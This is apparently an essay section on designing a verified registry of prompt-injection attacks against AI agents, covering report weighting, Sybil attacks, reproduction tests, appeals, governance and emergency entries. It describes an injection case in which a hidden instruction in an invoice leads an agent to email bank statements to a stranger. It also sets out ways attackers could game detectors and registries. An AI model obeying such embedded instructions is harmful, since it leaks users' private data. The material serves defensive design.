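Suppose 10% of the items that people report to a registry are real attacks. The odds that a given item is an attack are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that a deployer is five times as likely to send a report if the item is an attack as if it is harmless. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 5, so after $n$ reports

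$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{9}\times 5^{n}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}$$

Copies of a report add nothing after the first:

| Reports received | Probability if independent | Probability if all are copies of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 74% | 36% |
| 3 | 93% | 36% |
| 4 | 99% | 36% |

Three independent reports are strong evidence that an item is harmful, but if all three are copies of one report, the item is still more likely harmless than not. If a maintainer mistook thirty copies for independent reports, the formula would give odds of about 100 billion billion to one that the item is harmful. Even the first report may be weaker evidence than the table suggests. If it comes from a competitor who would make the accusation whether or not it was true, it provides no evidence, and the probability stays at 10%.

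If thousands of deployers have used a tool for a year without trouble, a starting probability of 0.1% may be more realistic than 10%. Three independent reports then raise the probability to only 11%, and six raise it to 94%.

Reports from different companies may not be independent. Three honest companies may all use the same injection detector, and if it wrongly flags a text at one, it will probably do so at all three. A registry should therefore ask how each reporter discovered the attack. A detector's alarm at one company and a record of money leaving an account at another are much better evidence together than two alarms from the same detector.

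### Why a registry can't count accounts

Counting accounts is especially risky when the reporters are agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, examined a social network for AI agents in early 2026. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but its database showed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Registrations were unlimited, so anyone could have created millions of agents with a simple program. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites research that traced most of the prompt injection observed there to a single actor.

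Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that Moltbook couldn't verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. For a registry, that distinction matters less than whether two agents have the same owner.

That problem is much older than AI agents. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, proved that a network without a trusted authority can't reliably tell many participants from one participant with many identities. Such a network can test newcomers, for example by making each account solve a computational puzzle, or it can let existing members vouch for them. Douceur proved four limits on these methods, which would affect a registry as follows:

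- Unequal resources: the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest reporter's computer. An attacker with thirty times as much computing power can solve thirty puzzles at once and get thirty accounts.
- Tests at different times: if each account takes a one-hour test when it registers, the attacker can pass thirty tests in thirty hours on one ordinary computer.
- Vouching by attackers: if a new account needs five vouchers, an attacker who already has five accounts can use them to approve any number of others.
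- Uncoordinated vouching: suppose there are 100 honest members, who test newcomers at different times. An attacker can present a different account to each group of five and get 20 accounts, even with a single weak computer.

These tests would work only if everyone had nearly equal resources and all members tested all accounts at the same time. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network, and they are no more realistic for deployers that range from freelancers to banks.

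A registry has a maintainer who can act as the trusted authority and verify who is behind each account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says such verification could eliminate Sybil attacks, but in practice someone has to do it manually or in person, which can be expensive and slow. The authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. Moltbook's exposed database, for example, contained keys that would have let an attacker take over any agent, including the most respected ones.

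Charging for accounts is easier, but a fee high enough to stop a dishonest vendor may also exclude honest freelancers. At $200 per account, a vendor could buy thirty accounts for $6,000, a small price for getting a competitor's product blocked.

Verification proves only that two reporters are different. They can still lie, work together or copy each other, so the maintainer has to examine the attack too.

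### Two reports arrive

The hypothetical registry in this section verifies its reporters and employs maintainers to test what they send. No existing registry for AI agents appears to combine all the controls described here. The design is inferred from the cases, most of which involved email, files or phishing sites, and nobody has tested it on agents.

The first report is false. A company wants to damage a competitor's calendar tool, which 5,000 deployers use. The company claims from thirty accounts that the tool copies users' keys to an outside server, and asks the registry to block the tool.

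The second report is true. A bookkeeping firm's agent has read an invoice with a hidden instruction to email a copy of the invoice, along with a client's bank statements, to a stranger. The firm proposes blocking every text that contains "send a copy of this invoice to", but honest suppliers also use that phrase.

**Verified reporters.** The company behind the thirty accounts must now identify itself, so its reports count once at most. The bookkeeping firm passes verification, but its rule is still just as broad. Verification might take several days, but each reporter does it only once. The registry should still read unverified tips without counting them as corroboration. PhishTank's record supports this, since its users accepted most reports from one-time submitters.

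A reporter's record can help maintainers decide what to read first, but it shouldn't replace checking each report. PromptIntel ranks agents on a leaderboard by reputation and approval rate. OpenSourceMalware, a public database of malicious software, may invite contributors with strong records to become reviewers, according to its *How we verify threat reports*. As on PhishTank, a patient attacker could build a good record with easy, correct reports.

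**Reproduction of the attack.** A maintainer installs the calendar tool on an isolated computer with fake keys and watches what it sends. The tool doesn't send the keys, so the maintainer doesn't add it to the blocklist. The tool could still be malicious, because such software can behave well for a while, but the accusers now need better evidence.

The maintainer also gives the invoice to a test agent. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction in 20% of runs, the maintainer has an 11% chance of missing the attack in ten runs and a 4% chance in fourteen. The attack in the second report is real, so reproducing it doesn't stop that report.

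This is probably the slowest check. OpenSourceMalware expects a first review to take 6 to 24 hours, and a second review of severe or complex cases to take 24 to 48 hours. The VirusTotal experiment is a reason to accept the delay, because companies that had examined Kaspersky Lab's test files would have found nothing harmful in them.

**An allowlist test.** The registry compares both proposed entries with a list of items known to be harmless or essential, which takes minutes. The calendar tool is on the list, so a second maintainer must approve any entry against it. The tool shouldn't be exempt from blocking, because someone could insert malicious code into its next update. Similarly, a match on one of MISP's warning lists calls for a closer look.

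The bookkeeping firm's phrase matches hundreds of ordinary supplier emails. The maintainer narrows the entry to the stranger's email address, which none of the harmless texts contain. The new entry will miss the attack if the address changes, but it won't stop legitimate invoices.

The harmless texts must include some that look like attacks. In the tests on PyPI, a detector from the company Deepset flagged none of the harmless texts in Deepset's own collection, but 242 of 339 (71%) in a collection designed to be difficult. These tests come from prompt-shield's developer, who competes with Deepset, but the code is public, so anyone can repeat them.

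**A trial in log-only mode.** Some subscribers now log what the entry would have blocked, but let everything through. If the maintainer had overlooked the supplier emails, they would soon appear in the logs. A trial is less useful against the false report, because it would show that thousands of agents use the calendar tool but not whether the tool steals keys.

How long a trial must run depends on the deployer's traffic. If an entry matches none of $n$ harmless inputs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of wrong matches is below $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 inputs without a wrong match. A deployer that reads a million inputs a day would have enough in 43 minutes, while one that reads 1,000 would need a month. A full working day would be safer than 43 minutes, because a short trial may miss some kinds of input, such as invoices that all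 arrive in the afternoon. BLAG's results support using local traffic, since knowing a network's legitimate senders removed most of its wrong blocks.

People should review the results of the trial. According to PyPI's *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications*, prompt-shield can adjust its thresholds automatically when users mark alarms as right or wrong. If a shared registry did this, an attacker could use several accounts to mark correct alarms as mistakes.

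### After an entry is published

Suppose the competitor bribes a maintainer and the calendar tool gets listed after all.

**Expiry.** An expiry date limits the damage from a wrong entry even if nobody notices the mistake. It also removes the stranger's email address once the thief has probably abandoned it. Expiry doesn't delay new entries, but maintainers must recheck old ones or let them lapse. With 1,000 entries that each last 30 days, that is about 33 a day. RFC 6471 also recommends temporary entries.

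**Appeal.** The registry tells the tool's maker what the tool is accused of and shares the evidence. If the maker appeals, a registry maintainer who had no part in the listing must reply within two days. Until the reply, agents ask their users about the tool instead of blocking it. Makers of malicious tools could appeal just to get this reprieve, so each entry should get it only once. DatabaseUSA waited two years for an explanation, which shows why the reply needs a deadline.

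Nobody owns the phrase in the bookkeeping firm's original rule, so there is nobody to notify about it. If that rule had been published, the first people to notice might have been suppliers whose invoices went unpaid. The registry should therefore accept appeals from anyone an entry affects, and agents should name the entry when they refuse something because of it.

The registry keeps a public change log that records each listing, correction and withdrawal, with the date and the reason. OpenSourceMalware keeps earlier versions of its entries and records who changed them and when, whereas PhishTank overwrote old decisions.

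In the calendar tool's case, the log would show who approved the entry and that no second maintainer had signed it. Other registries could also see how the invoice rule changed and avoid copying the broad version. Each record can include a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone rewrites an old record, the fingerprints no longer match the copies that outsiders have kept.

Keeping a log doesn't delay anything, but maintainers may have to withhold details that would help an attacker. The log could also list maintainers by staff number to protect them from harassment, as long as an auditor can find out who they are.

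### When a funder wants a rival blocked

These controls help little if the people who run them want the wrong result. Suppose the calendar tool's competitor is the registry's largest funder and holds one of the nine seats on the committee that approves entries. Vendors that sell products for agents hold four of the other seats.

The first rule should require every member who sells a competing product to abstain. If only the funder abstains, the other four vendors can still produce a tie with the four members who sell nothing. Two of those vendors may also make calendar tools. If they do, the rule would exclude them too, leaving six voters, four of them neutral. The Enigma ruling on blocking a direct competitor is a good reason for such a rule.

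Recusal doesn't help if the funder wants a report against its own product to be ignored, because the report could sit unread for months without a vote. The change log should therefore include the number and age of rejected and waiting reports. It shouldn't name the accused products, since many of the accusations will be false.

The registry can more easily refuse a funder's request if it has several funders. It may not survive losing a company that pays 60% of its budget, but if no funder can pay more than 20%, a modest reserve could cover the loss of one for a year. SORBS had a single corporate owner and closed with hardly any notice when that owner decided to stop. The registry also shouldn't take income from the owners of listed items, because it could then gain from wrong entries, as UCEPROTECT could.

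An outside auditor should recheck a random sample of entries. If a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the registry's error rate is probably below 1%, by the same $3/n$ rule as in the log-only trial. The auditor should sample rejected reports too. If the registry accepted 40 of 50 reports about outsiders' tools but only 5 of 50 about members' tools, the auditor should examine the evidence in each case to find out why, since the members' tools may really be safer.

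Subscribers also need the right to copy the data and start another registry. ORBS's successors could rebuild only the part of its list that they could retest, so a copy is much more useful if it includes the evidence. A second organisation could hold any evidence that contains private emails, in case the registry fails. Subscribers' ability to leave may also discourage abuse by the registry, though less so if they would lose most future reports.

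The shutdown plan should follow RFC 6471 by giving early warning, emptying the list and continuing to pay for the domain. Many agents will keep using their last copy of the feed, so each copy should have its own expiry date, after which the software only logs matches. If copies expired within a few hours, an attacker could switch off everyone's protection by blocking updates for that long. Three days might be a reasonable compromise for a feed that agents normally download every hour.

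### Can a careful registry be fast enough?

All this checking could defeat the purpose of the registry. Suppose an attack reaches 100 new deployers an hour, and the attacker changes the address and wording after 12 hours. An entry that takes 36 hours to check protects none of those 1,200 deployers, while an entry published after one hour could protect 1,100 of them. An entry published after PhishTank's average delay of 16 hours, or SAFE's four business days, would also come too late to protect any of them.

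This is a serious objection, and making every check slightly faster wouldn't overcome it. A better solution is to publish emergency entries with less evidence, but to limit what they cover and how long they last:

| | Ordinary entry | Emergency entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Full review and a log-only trial | One verified report, one successful reproduction and the allowlist test |
| Widest scope | A site, a tool or a text pattern | One page, one version of a tool or one address |
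| Time to publish | One to three days | About an hour |
| Duration | 30 days | 24 hours |
| Renewal | After a recheck | Only after a full review |
| Effect on running tasks | Block | Ask a person |

One report and one successful reproduction can be enough. Suppose a reproduction is 20 times as likely to succeed if the item is a real attack as if it isn't. If the probability that the attack is real starts at 10%, the report raises it to 36% and the successful reproduction raises it to 92%. That is almost as high as it would be after three independent reports, and the registry doesn't have to wait for two more victims.

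Reproducing an attack can't rule out that the reporter planted it, so the entry should cover a single page. If the shop owner planted a customer review, the competitor would then lose agents' visits to that page for a day, and the trick wouldn't work on the same page again without a full review.

The false report against the calendar tool would fail at the reproduction step. If someone had put malicious code into that day's update, an emergency entry could block that version while deployers went back to the previous one. Blocking even one version of such a popular tool could interrupt thousands of agents, so a second maintainer should still approve the entry, at any hour.

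Emergency entries also require faster distribution. With MoltThreats' 48-hour sync, an entry that lasts 24 hours could expire before many agents had downloaded it. With hourly syncing, the slowest agents in the example would receive it two hours after the attack began, when 1,000 of the 1,200 deployers were still unaffected.

An attacker who uses new wording and a new address for every victim can evade emergency entries, so deployers would still need other controls, such as an approved list of recipients.
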